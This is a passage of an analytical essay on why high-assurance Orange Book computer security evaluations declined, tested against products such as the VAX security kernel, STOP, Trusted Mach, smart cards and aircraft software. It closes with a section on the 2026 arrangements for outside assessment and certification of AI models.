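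The objection to time-sharing was weak, since agencies were already buying time-shared machines. The reluctance to pay for the other services is easier to defend, but the Air Force's own 1972 panel had estimated that the lack of secure systems cost the Air Force alone $100 million a year. By Schell's estimate, the programme had spent roughly $9 million since 1971, which working systems would have recovered in about five weeks at that rate. The leaders must have doubted either the panel's estimate or the programme's chances of success.

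The cut left the NCSC without a commercial product to show vendors. In 1982 its only example of B3 was still the redesigned Multics, which was never completed. SCOMP, the first A1 system, survived, but Schell had designed it to handle communications for the secure Multics. He had paid for it partly with Pentagon money intended for paper and printer ribbons.

Without the cut, the project might still not have produced a commercially successful product. Schell says the team had a formal specification and a fairly detailed design, while Lipner says work stopped early in the design phase. Even a finished version would have run on the unpopular Multics hardware.

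The Air Force did get a high-assurance system when it insisted on one. Strategic Air Command wanted to send new targets to its missiles electronically, and had to be sure that nobody could alter the targets. Schell's office wrote a request for proposals that required a security kernel and a formal model. Contractors protested that this was unachievable, with IBM among the most vocal, and the Air Force withdrew the request. Schell's superiors then ordered him to remove every mention of a security kernel. He had his staff replace the term throughout, keep the definitions unchanged and reissue the request. IBM won the contract and built SACDIN, which Schell believes would have earned an A1 rating.

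SACDIN is good evidence that contractors could build such systems even though they said they could not. It is weaker evidence about the Orange Book, because the government paid IBM to develop SACDIN for a single customer, whereas vendors under the Orange Book were expected to spend their own money without a guaranteed buyer.

### A centre inside the NSA

Shortly before the Air Force programme ended in 1976, Schell attended meetings about a possible computer security centre. The armed services and other agencies agreed only that the centre should not be at the NSA. The NSA ran its computers in closed buildings and had no urgent need for multilevel security. The services feared that the NSA would set a standard too high for anyone to meet.

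Stephen Walker was also wary of the NSA's communications security staff, who were used to telling contractors in secret exactly what to build. He wanted to persuade companies openly to put security into their ordinary products, so early in 1980 he proposed a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, when Walker explained this to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, that August, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the President to stop it. Then he calmly offered to host the centre at the NSA, which he had already arranged in private with Walker's superior. Walker won one concession, that the centre would be separate from the communications security organisation.

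Putting a civilian agency in charge of evaluation might have helped sales of evaluated products outside defence. Vendors told the National Academies committee that the Orange Book had limited appeal there, partly because customers associated it with the military. But Inman doubted that the Bureau could do the job adequately, and the NSA had money and security specialists.

The NSA was also a poor first customer for the products its own centre, the NCSC, rated. Schell's superior told him to find commercial products that the agency could trust with its most sensitive data even if the KGB had built them. Schell sensed that his superior did not think this was possible. The NCSC later ran a B2 Multics system for its evaluators, but Schaefer could not persuade its director or most of its office chiefs to use it. If they had used it, they could have shown other agencies that managers could do their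 everyday work on such a system, or learned why managers could not.

Another early decision directed the centre's effort towards the lower classes. Schell wanted the government to pay for A1 evaluations, perhaps share the cost at B3, and charge vendors for everything below. Officials could find no workable way to charge a company for an evaluation, so the government paid for all of them. Vendors still had to pay for their own preparation, but a C2 applicant could take up the time of scarce evaluators without being charged for it.

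The centre's independence did not last. In 1985 the NSA merged its computer security and communications security functions, and in 1990 it absorbed the NCSC's research and evaluation work. Schell says that the centre's leading specialists had all left within two years of the change. While he was there, he had struggled to stop companies from hiring his young engineers, but a few years after the merger he saw almost nobody at the centre he would have wanted to hire. He also blames academic researchers, some of whom opposed making the Orange Book a national standard because a standard might suggest that the research was finished.

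Losing experts would have made evaluations slower and less predictable, which mattered most in the higher classes. But Schell had left in 1984, and he calls his explanation of the merger speculative. He had already failed to get computer security staff a proper career path at the NSA, so many of them might have left anyway. The merged organisation also kept working on high assurance, completing twelve of the fifteen evaluations at B2 or above after 1990.

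### The Computer Security Act and "C2 by '92"

In 1984 a presidential directive extended the NSA's role to sensitive but unclassified government data. Civil libertarians objected to an intelligence agency supervising civilian computers. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for setting security standards for unclassified federal systems. A vendor that wanted to sell one rated product across the government now had to deal with two authorities.

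The Act could also have raised demand, because it made agencies identify their sensitive systems and plan how to protect them. The National Academies committee reported that this planning fell short of expectations. High-assurance vendors probably lost few sales because of the Act, since agencies without classified data had little use for mandatory labels.

The C2 directive of July 1987, which the NCSC promoted as "C2 by '92", had a larger effect. Schell had helped design the criteria around different levels of threat. In his account, division C protected against amateurs, such as a bored college student, division B against enemies who might plant hostile code in applications, and only division A against enemies who could tamper with the operating system itself. The government had now made C2 its general requirement, even for some systems with classified data. An agency that bought a C2 product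 had complied with the policy, and an official who wanted B2 still had to justify the extra expense.

Lipner's counts allow a rough check on what the policy achieved:

| Class | Evaluations a year, 1984–1990 | Evaluations a year, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B2, B3 and A1 together | 0.4 | 1.5 |

C2 evaluations rose by nearly half, while B1 evaluations rose fivefold even though the policy did not require B1. Some vendors may have aimed one level higher to stand out, since a B1 product also satisfied a C2 requirement. Repeat evaluations also inflate the B1 figure. The figures are consistent with Lipner's view that the policy worked, but they cannot show how much of the growth it caused, partly because the first period includes more than three years after the policy began.

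Lipner also suggests that the policy was partly a response to failure. By the late 1980s few products had reached the higher classes, and he thinks the NCSC's leaders had probably begun to accept the limits of mandatory controls. If so, the high-assurance market was already weak before "C2 by '92". The policy still showed any vendor considering B2 that the government no longer expected most agencies to buy it.

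### Export controls on the best systems

Vendors could export computers rated below B3 under ordinary commercial rules, but a system that had earned B3 or A1, or could have earned either rating, needed export approval for each customer and each use. The same restrictions covered technical documents and even conference papers about such systems. For the software that checked A1 proofs, the United States also required an informal agreement with the foreign government to monitor how the customer installed and ran it.

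The government had a serious reason for this. Secure computers in an adversary's hands would hinder intelligence collection by American agencies, including the NSA, which ran the evaluations. The National Academies committee accepted the general concern but concluded that a B3 or A1 rating did not by itself make a product militarily critical. The criteria were public, so foreign companies could build to them too. NSA officials who briefed the committee gave some support to this conclusion.

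The government received about 15 export applications a year for three years and approved all of them. About half were from American companies sending technical data to their own subsidiaries. But companies that expected delay or refusal may never have applied, so the approvals are an incomplete measure of the controls' effect. Digital Equipment's engineers called the controls "extremely onerous" and expected them to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies.

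Export controls did the most damage to the one strategy that could have made high assurance cheap, which was for a vendor to build B3 security into its standard operating system and spread the cost over all its customers. Every foreign sale of that system would then have needed a munitions licence. Major computer companies made half or more of their sales abroad, so losing those sales would have at least doubled the development cost that each remaining customer had to cover.

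Export rules cannot explain the shortage of B2 products, because B2 was the highest class vendors could export freely. If the rules had been the main obstacle, vendors should have clustered at B2. Instead, there were six evaluations at B2 and nine at B3 or A1. The numbers are small, and some of the nine were for products like Blacker that did not depend on exports, but something other than export controls was still stopping vendors before B3.

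Secrecy also slowed the spread of knowledge. Clark Weissman of the System Development Corporation presented a paper on Blacker's design at a 1988 conference, but permission to publish it was withdrawn, so other developers had to wait until 1992 to read about one of the few successful A1 projects.

### Waiting for the NSA's own products

Schell also accuses the NSA of competing with the vendors it evaluated. He says Gemini had about 30 promising customers, who all decided to wait for MISSI, a family of multilevel security products that the NSA was planning. They reasoned that the NSA would certainly approve its own products, but Gemini could not promise them approval. According to Schell, the multilevel products never came, and the NSA then announced other projects that had the same effect. He cites a paper by Bell in which the head of Boeing's A1 project blamed the NSA for putting the A1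 vendors out of business.

The mechanism is plausible, because a buyer who needs the NSA's approval has good reason to prefer the NSA's design. But Gemini was selling a rival product, and customers who said they were waiting may have been politely declining it. Schell admits he cannot speak personally to Boeing's complaint. MISSI was a 1990s programme, so it may have kept the market from recovering, but it could not have caused Digital Equipment's cancellation in 1990.

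After the Cold War, the armed forces turned to ordinary commercial products, which MacKenzie and Pottinger expected to offer about C2 security. This shift hurt specialised vendors, who had few other customers, but it also came too late to have caused the vicious circle of high prices and low sales, which had begun in the 1980s, while defence spending was still high.

### Neglect or a reasonable judgement

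Schell thinks officials treated inconvenience and grave damage to the country as comparable. When he visited Russia around 1990, its security officials worried about little besides hidden code in software, while few American officers he spoke to found the subject interesting. But Russia was importing Western software, so its officials had more reason to suspect what they bought.

American officials could also use separate networks instead of multilevel systems. A multilevel system would have saved most agencies money and trouble, but they could do without one. Where they could not, as with SACDIN and Blacker, the government paid for high assurance. Much of what Schell calls neglect looks like a judgement that the benefits elsewhere were too small. That judgement is harder to defend for systems that mixed classified data and relied on C2.

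The government can still be blamed for inconsistency. Schell recalls that companies helped draft the criteria because they expected purchasing contracts to require particular classes, including A1. But they commented mostly on the lower classes, and their decision-makers never believed there would be a market for A1. Agencies then habitually waived security requirements, which proved those decision-makers right.

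### Whether a B2 mandate could have worked

If a mandate helped to produce C2 systems, a B2 mandate might have helped to produce B2 systems. That would have depended on whether government sales justified the cost of compliance. As an invented example, suppose a vendor makes $10 million a year from selling its operating system to the government. A C2 rating would cost $2 million, so the vendor would comply with a C2 mandate at once. A B2 rating would cost $20 million, or two years of that income, because the vendor would have to restructure the system.

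If agencies enforce a B2 mandate for three years, the vendor stands to lose $30 million by ignoring it, so spending $20 million to comply is worthwhile. If they waive it for half their purchases, the vendor stands to lose only $15 million, which is less than the cost of complying. In general, the vendor complies only if (1 − *w*) × *G* × *n* is greater than *C*, where *w* is the share of purchases with a waiver, *G* is the vendor's yearly profit from government sales, *n* is the number of years of enforcement and *C* is the cost of compliance. In this example, the vendor complies only if agencies waive the mandate for less than a third of their purchases.

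Agencies would probably have waived the requirement more often than that, at least at first, because they could not stop buying computers while vendors redesigned their products. The Air Force had already dropped even a C2 requirement for personal computers. The NCSC would also have been a bottleneck, since by 1990 it was completing about five evaluations a year, mostly in the lower classes. Twenty B2 applications would have taken four years at that rate, and B2 evaluations were slower.

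The government did create a market for another kind of security product, the STU-III secure telephone. According to the National Academies committee, the NSA had five companies compete to design it, and three of them made products. Their telephones were on sale less than three years after the contracts, although years of research came first. The price of a secure unit fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000. In 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand and lent most of them to contractors, since a secure call needs a secure telephone at both ends.

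A telephone is much easier to secure than an operating system, because it has one main job and does not have to run customers' existing software. But the NSA also gave the telephone manufacturers a large customer committed to buying the result, which it never did for most Orange Book vendors. To do the same for B2 operating systems, the government would probably have had to pay for much of the redesign, returning to the contracts that Walker had wanted the criteria to replace.

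## Testing the explanations against particular products and later schemes

Each of the five explanations implies something about which products should have failed, when, and what would have saved them:

| Explanation | Products that should fail | When they should fail | What should have saved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow evaluation | Commercial products with newer, unrated rivals | While waiting for a rating, or soon after it | Faster evaluators |
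| High cost and weak demand | Products with few buyers to share the cost | Whenever the vendor makes a realistic sales forecast | A committed buyer or a much larger market |
| Personal computers and networks | Time-sharing systems, but not network devices | From the late 1980s | A version for workstations and networks |
| Wrong threats | Products for businesses, but not for defence | From the start | Freedom to choose other security features |
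| Policy neglect | Products that depend on government orders or exports | After waivers, budget cuts or export restrictions | Enforced purchasing rules and easier exports |

The A1 product that Digital Equipment cancelled in 1990 is a good first test because it was nearly finished and the manager who stopped it explained the decision.

### The VAX security kernel

The security kernel for the VAX, Digital's main line of minicomputers, was a virtual machine monitor, software that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run its own copy of VMS or Ultrix, the operating systems Digital's customers already used, while the kernel kept the machines apart. Paul Karger and four colleagues described the design in a 1991 retrospective. Customers could have kept much of their software, so the kernel avoided one common objection to high-assurance systems.

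Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study the next year was favourable. A research prototype was running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. By then the VAX model the kernel ran on was near the end of its life, and was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest machines. If hardware performance doubled every two years, new computers became nearly six times as fast between the prototype and the field test. The team had also left out Ethernet support to save development time, and potential users complained.

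The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal top-level specification would have been more than 12,000 lines long, but the team never completed it. The developers admitted to MacKenzie and Pottinger that they had not coordinated the formal work with the programming as closely as they wanted. They were still confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and the field test went well, but the NCSC never finished evaluating it.

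Steven Lipner, the manager responsible for the kernel, cancelled it because he thought too few customers would buy it. He also expected export controls to interfere with foreign sales. Digital had plans to add Ethernet and move to newer hardware, but he was not convinced that sales would ever pay for the work. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users.

Cancelling so late is stronger evidence of weak demand than refusing to start would have been. Suppose, with invented figures, that Digital had spent $30 million, needed another $5 million to finish, and expected $10 million from sales after production and support costs. It should have finished, because the $30 million was already gone and finishing would have brought in $5 million more than it cost. Stopping made sense only if Digital expected sales to bring in less than the remaining cost, or if its engineers could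 earn the company more on other work. The high cost of the first eight years therefore cannot by itself explain the cancellation.

Slow evaluation also explains little of the kernel's failure. It failed before it had a rating, and its hardware had aged during development. The prospect of a long evaluation may have counted against it, since Blacker's detailed evaluation took five years, but Lipner cited the market, the old hardware and the missing features.

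The move to workstations hurt the kernel. Lipner said that Digital was ready to offer an A1 time-sharing system "in a world that had largely moved to work stations". But a networked version might not have sold, since SCOMP had sold badly even while most customers still used shared machines.

The kernel's design kept its reputation. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) drew lessons for other designers from the kernel's layered structure, its access controls and the work of verifying it. Lipner was the manager who had cancelled the product, and Mary Ellen Zurko had helped to build the kernel and had co-written the 1991 retrospective.

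### How STOP stayed on the market

SCOMP was also a commercial failure, but the defence company BAE Systems was still selling its descendant, an operating system called STOP, in 2014. The Gemini kernel, now called GEMSOS, lasted too, and its current seller was still marketing it in 2017. Lipner overlooks it in calling STOP the only survivor of the high-assurance products.

STOP's owners moved it to hardware that customers were buying, whereas the VAX kernel had been tied to one ageing model of computer. In a press release announcing a new certificate, BAE Systems (2012) said that STOP could run on any physical or virtual machine with an x86 processor, the type in most personal computers and servers. It also claimed that STOP performed as well as other commercial operating systems.

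The owners also accepted lower ratings. Honeywell had already given up A1 for B3 when it moved SCOMP to newer hardware. By 2012, STOP was certified at EAL4+ under the Common Criteria, which grade assurance from EAL1 to EAL7. The plus sign means that a product met some requirements beyond its level. *What is a High Assurance Operating System*, on BAE Systems' website, reserves that term for systems designed to reach EAL6 or higher and mathematically proven to work as intended. STOP's 2012 certificate did not establish either. STOP may still have been sounder than its certificate required, because a level records only what the evaluators checked.

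The mail guard built on LOCK served a similar market but did not make the same transition. The NSA adopted the guard without waiting for an A1 evaluation because it accepted the developers' own assurance argument, and Smith heard that military command centres were still using the guard in about 2007. But the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA did not want to pay for a more portable version. Smith says the agency turned instead to SELinux, which adds mandatory access control to Linux without formal assurance.

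A committed buyer could therefore keep a high-assurance product in use for years without a rating, but someone still had to pay to move it to each new generation of hardware. STOP's history fits the explanations based on demand and on the change in computing. It also shows that a product could survive both problems if its owner kept it up to date and accepted less assurance.

### Trusted Mach and the commercial laboratories

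If slow government evaluators were the main obstacle, commercial ones should have done better. The US government had a chance to compare them in the 1990s on one product, the operating system Trusted Mach. Stephen Walker's consultancy, Trusted Information Systems, was developing it with money from ARPA. The NSA was evaluating it for B3, and from September 1991 commercial laboratories in Britain and Germany also evaluated it under the European criteria, ITSEC, for the same security functions at assurance level E5.

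Flahavin, Eisen and colleagues (1997), in *Report on the TMACH Experiment*, compared the three evaluations. They criticised the American process for several reasons:

- The NSA had little commercial pressure to finish, so a product could be out of date when it received its certificate.
- Evaluators used their new knowledge to get better-paid jobs, and their departure caused further delay.
- The NSA expected particular designs, such as a reference monitor, whereas the Europeans accepted any design that met the product's stated security goals.
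- The agency could refuse to evaluate a product if it doubted that the product had a market.

Five of the six authors worked for the commercial laboratories, so they had a stake in this comparison. They also acknowledged that the NSA could examine a product more widely than a laboratory that did only what its contract required, and that NSA evaluators shared ideas freely because they were not competitors.

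The laboratories still could not produce a certificate, because they had no finished product to evaluate. The developers changed the system's architecture partway through, and the laboratories had to examine it again. The design was not stable enough for them to plan the rest of the work until September 1996, five years after they had started. The British team reached full strength that November and aimed to finish by the end of July 1997. The evaluation ended in January 1997, when development of Trusted Mach ended.

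As with the VAX kernel, most of the delay came from development, which faster evaluators could not have shortened. The high-assurance requirements may have slowed development, though. E5 required the developers to describe the design in a semiformal notation, so they invented one, and the British and German teams had to agree on what several requirements meant. Much of this work arose because the product was the first, and a second would probably have taken less time.

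### What changed under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria extended the European approach to many more countries after 1999. Vendors could choose which security features to have evaluated and could hire a commercial laboratory to evaluate them. One certificate could count in several countries. Previously, the NCSC had accepted only American vendors, and many products had needed a second evaluation in Europe. By about 2014, 17 countries were performing Common Criteria evaluations and another nine accepted the results.

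The Common Criteria therefore removed several of the obstacles that people had blamed for the Orange Book's decline. Vendors responded by having many more products evaluated. According to Smith, the number of evaluations stayed at 200 to 300 a year after 2007, compared with 76 in the whole history of the Orange Book. But very few products went above EAL4, the most common level, which is roughly comparable to B1 and which some specialists considered "barely tolerable".

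Evaluation remained fairly slow even at EAL4. Smith cites a 2006 US Government Accountability Office report in which evaluations ranged from nine months and $150,000 to 25 months and $350,000. Even the quickest took only a little less than the year the NSA programme had quoted for C2 and B1. The Common Criteria were therefore a weak test of whether fast evaluation would have brought vendors back.

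Products may also have clustered at EAL4 because of limits on mutual recognition. BAE Systems described EAL4+ as the highest rating that countries had agreed to recognise from each other. A vendor that went higher could not count on other countries to accept the extra assurance, and might have needed their separate approval. Some of the shortage of higher certificates may reflect this rule rather than a lack of interest in security.

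The Common Criteria provide clearer evidence against the NCSC's expectation that vendors would start at a low assurance level and move up. Smith followed evaluations under all the schemes from 1984 to 2006 and found that few products changed level. Many vendors tried evaluation once and gave it up, while others hired permanent staff for it and continued. He also estimated that only 3 to 6 percent of the products reviewed in security magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated, though the figure for firewalls was about 20 percent.

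High assurance returned for some products, but mostly small ones. *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011) lists Integrity and GEMSOS among the few approved high-assurance platforms for handling several classification levels. A version of Integrity from Green Hills Software had reached EAL6+ in 2008. It was a separation kernel, which keeps programs in isolated compartments and leaves most of an operating system's usual services to them. PikeOS, another separation kernel, received an EAL5 certificate in 2022, according to atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates*.

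The same list includes IBM's mainframe add-on RACF, which earned only C1 in 1984 but received an EAL5+ certificate in 2022. The 2022 evaluation covered only RACF, not the whole operating system.

These cases support the European argument that linking features to assurance had kept simple products out of the top classes, but not the idea that separating the two would bring back high-assurance versions of ordinary operating systems. The separation also created extra work for vendors, who often needed expert help to describe what their product was supposed to protect against. The laboratories rejected the first such description for Trusted Mach.

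Buyers also had to combine certified products into working systems. Weissman and Levin looked at a dozen security products under development in the mid-2000s. All apparently met the US requirement that products for national security systems pass an evaluation under approved criteria. But each needed additional untrusted software to work with the customer's other equipment, so the complete system was not certified. The same weakness had limited Orange Book ratings once offices connected their computers.

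### The end of broad operating-system evaluation

In the late 1990s, outside researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. By 2005, some of the national bodies that ran Common Criteria evaluations were questioning whether the process worked. They eventually concluded that examining products in detail, and the extensive design documents this required, brought no benefit. They replaced it with precise lists of security features and tests to check that each feature worked.

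In March 2014 the US body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), applied this judgement to operating systems, saying that broad evaluations did not improve their security enough to justify the cost. It now required operating systems to pass specified tests of particular functions. Oracle, for example, had Oracle Linux 7 certified against NIAP's list of requirements and at EAL1, the lowest assurance level.

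Such tests can miss much of what a product does. In February 2025, NIAP updated its acceptance rules to require evaluations to cover a product's "core functionality", which it defined as the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, from the evaluation company atsec, summed up the change by advising against leaving core functionality out of an evaluation.

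The 2014 decision was a judgment of the evaluations that governments had been doing, most of which were at EAL4 or below. It provides little evidence about whether A1-style analysis would have made operating systems safer, because almost no operating system had gone through it. Verification technology had also improved. Heiser and Elphinstone describe seL4, a very small kernel, as the first operating-system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The Orange Book's writers had given up on this kind of code proof. NIAP dropped broad evaluation after code proof had become possible, at least for small kernels, so technical difficulty is not a complete explanation.

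### Smart cards, tachographs and aircraft

Rigorous certification did last for some other products. Smith mentions two that became common under the later schemes: smart cards, and the devices (now digital tachographs) that record the distance travelled by commercial vehicles in Europe. Smart-card chip makers routinely seek certificates at EAL5 or EAL6, well above the usual level for operating systems.

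A smart card has little software and a few well-defined jobs, such as keeping a secret key and using it to approve payments. It doesn't have to run the customer's existing programs. A manufacturer can sell the same chip for years and in very large numbers. If the formal work on a chip cost $4 million, roughly what the comparable work on LOCK cost, and the manufacturer sold 40 million chips, that work would add 10 cents to the cost of each chip.

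The buyers also have good reasons to insist on certification, because the threat they face is familiar fraud rather than a foreign spy who leaves no trace. A bank gives the card to someone who may be a thief or may lose it to one, and the bank often has to cover the losses. European law requires certified tachographs in most new heavy lorries because drivers and their employers can gain by falsifying the record.

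These products have had flaws despite being certified. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a widely used software library in Infineon's security chips generated weak encryption keys. Some of the affected chips had high-level Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards until their owners updated them. Governments and banks still required certified chips after this.

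Aircraft software is a better comparison for a large operating system, because an airliner may carry millions of lines of it. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration use the DO-178C standard, which sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, developers must trace every requirement through the design and code to the tests. Among other things, the tests must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's result by itself.

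An airliner without the regulator's approval cannot carry passengers. This differs from Orange Book ratings in several ways:

- A manufacturer that skips the work has nothing to sell, so it risks all its revenue and not just its sales to a few agencies.
- Its competitors have to do the same work, so none of them can undercut it with a cheaper, uncertified aircraft.
- Airlines do not have to judge the quality of the software, because the regulator has already set a minimum.
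- The software runs on known equipment in one type of aircraft, which may stay in production for decades.
- Crashes are public, and the manufacturer may have to pay for them.

Certification has failed in aviation too. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responded to false readings from a single sensor by pushing the nose down. The software largely did what Boeing had designed it to do, but the design was dangerous. Peter Neumann had warned that code proofs have the same problem. Regulators grounded the aircraft, tightened their supervision and kept requiring certification.

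Green Hills had sold Integrity-178B, the version of Integrity that reached EAL6+, for use in aircraft, and had named it after the edition of the aviation standard then in force. Because the company had already done demanding work for the aviation regulator, it had less left to do for the security evaluation. Most Orange Book vendors had no other customers who would pay for the same evidence.

The following table compares the conditions that might explain why some products lasted:

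| Product | Size and rate of change | Who wanted the assurance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX security kernel | Almost 50,000 statements, on hardware that soon aged | A few likely government customers, none committed | Cancelled before a rating |
| Blacker | Specialised network devices | The Defense Department, for its own network | A1 rating in 1991 |
| STOP | A general-purpose system, moved to new hardware | Customers with specialised security needs | Still on sale in 2014, at lower assurance |
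| Smart-card chips | Small, and similar for years | Banks and governments | High certificates are routine |
| Flight-control software | Large, but tied to one type of aircraft | Regulators, with the power to forbid flights | Demanding certification continues |

Small size helps, but aircraft software shows that it is not necessary. Slow change also helps, because a certificate stays useful for longer. Blacker, smart cards and flight-control software also each had a customer or regulator that required the assurance, whereas the VAX kernel had no such customer or regulator. STOP is a partial exception, since it survived with specialised customers but with certificates at lower assurance levels.

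This comparison cannot show how much each condition contributed, because smart cards met all of them at once. They were small products that changed slowly, sold in huge numbers and had buyers who insisted on evaluation. The "C2 by '92" policy does show that a requirement alone is not enough to produce high assurance, because vendors met C2 and mostly stopped near there. Aviation regulators, by contrast, demanded much more and rarely accepted an alternative.

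### Where Lipner, Schaefer and Schell stood

Much of the evidence about the Orange Book comes from three people with different stakes in the outcome. Lipner cancelled the VAX kernel, a decision that looks wise if the market was small. He later created a rival to the Orange Book's approach, Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which is a set of practices that the company's own developers follow to make software more secure. He now describes formal security models and mandatory controls as "blind alleys".

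However, Lipner's claim about weak demand has good support from Honeywell and IBM, which came to similar conclusions about their own high-assurance products and had no reason to defend him. His broader view that the Orange Book did more harm than good depends more on his own judgement. He says it is an open question whether vendors would have added C2's security features without the Orange Book.

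Marvin Schaefer, who put most of the blame on the evaluation process, was well placed inside the NCSC to describe vendors who gave up partway through it. He was less likely to hear about companies that decided from their sales forecasts not to apply. Someone in his position would tend to overestimate the importance of delay, even if everything he reported was accurate.

Roger Schell designed much of the approach and later worked for companies that sold it. Aesec (2017), the seller of GEMSOS, quotes his claim that at least six systems based on security kernels ran for years without "a single reported security patch". On a panel with Smith in 2013, Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch and gave Blacker and the evaluated version of Multics as examples. Some NSA veterans agreed that one of the agency's Multics systems had run for 20 years without any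 patches.

Smith had used Multics systems whose operators did patch them over time, and he pointed out that nobody had shown the unpatched one stayed secure. A lack of patches is weak evidence of security, because these systems had few users, many were in guarded buildings, and a spy who found a flaw would not have reported it. If Schell is right, the technology was better than its critics thought, but that would not show that more customers wanted it.

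Lipner and Schell disagree more about who was responsible than about what happened. Both think that government customers bought too few high-assurance products to change what vendors built. Lipner sees this as a limit the NCSC should have recognised, while Schell sees it as a choice that better officials would have made differently. Because the two men have opposite interests, their shared view that the government bought too little is more reliable than either's explanation for it.

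### Which causes can be separated

The VAX kernel and Trusted Mach help distinguish the effects of slow evaluation from those of slow development. Both products aged or changed for years before any evaluator could have approved them. Faster NCSC evaluations would have helped vendors with finished products, such as Honeywell with Multics, but would probably not have saved the VAX kernel or Trusted Mach.

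Rapid change in computing made delays both longer and more damaging. Hardware was improving so quickly that each year of delay did more harm. The shift to workstations and networks also led customers to expect new features, which a high-assurance team had to analyse before including. The VAX team saved time by leaving out Ethernet support, but this made the kernel less attractive to the customers who were supposed to pay for it.

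The Common Criteria let vendors choose security features partly independently of the assurance level. Small kernels and smart cards benefited from this freedom, so the Orange Book's fixed combinations of features and assurance had probably excluded some useful products. But vendors of ordinary operating systems had the same freedom and still chose modest assurance. The Orange Book's wrong threat model therefore explains the lack of small high-assurance products better than it explains the lack of high-assurance operating systems.

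Weak demand and policy neglect are the hardest explanations to separate, because the government was both the main customer for high assurance and the body that made the rules. When an agency waived a security requirement, it both reduced demand and undermined the policy. Only an enforced B2 mandate would have tested the two explanations separately, and the government never imposed one. Strict rules can sustain costly assurance, as they do in aviation, but an airline cannot carry passengers without certified aircraft, whereas a defence agency could avoid B2 by buying ordinary computers and keeping its networks apart.

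## Which explanations threaten the certification of AI systems

No US regulator approves AI models the way aviation regulators approve aircraft, so a developer can release a model that no outsider has examined. Most outside checks on AI in late 2026 are voluntary, and few amount to certification.

### What outside checking now consists of

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The two-page accord creates no legal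 duties.

It also had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The White House called the standards "internal", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so each company can apparently write its own.

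Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the long disputes over the Orange Book's wording support her point.

A presidential order of June 2026 offers developers a government review of up to 30 days before they release a model. Developers can decline, and the government cannot block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, a coalition was still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

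The European Union's AI Act comes closer to certification. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, a company must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Companies assess most of these systems themselves, but an outside body must check some, including AI in many medical devices. Companies that follow official "harmonised standards" are presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies fell behind in writing them. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

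The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must test them and report serious incidents, but do not need a certificate.

Some developers have started writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, though OpenAI makes these decisions itself.

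Independent assessors examine some of the developers' claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models, sometimes before release, but developers do not need its approval. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work on the company's premises, under rules on access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

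| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check against | Can a failure stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | The company's own standards, so far | Only if the company decides |
| June 2026 federal review | The US government | A framework still unpublished in September | No |
| EU conformity assessment | The company, or an outside body for some systems | The AI Act and its harmonised standards | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the rules apply |
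| Safety case | The developer | Its own argument and evidence | Only if the developer decides |
| METR's reviews | METR | The developer's claims | No |

### Assessment time and release dates

As with Orange Book ratings, the number of releases a verdict falls behind is the time an assessment takes (*T*) divided by the interval between releases (*R*).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, an average of 86 days apart. OpenAI's pace in autumn 2026 was similar or faster. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has an entry for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, dated 65 days later.

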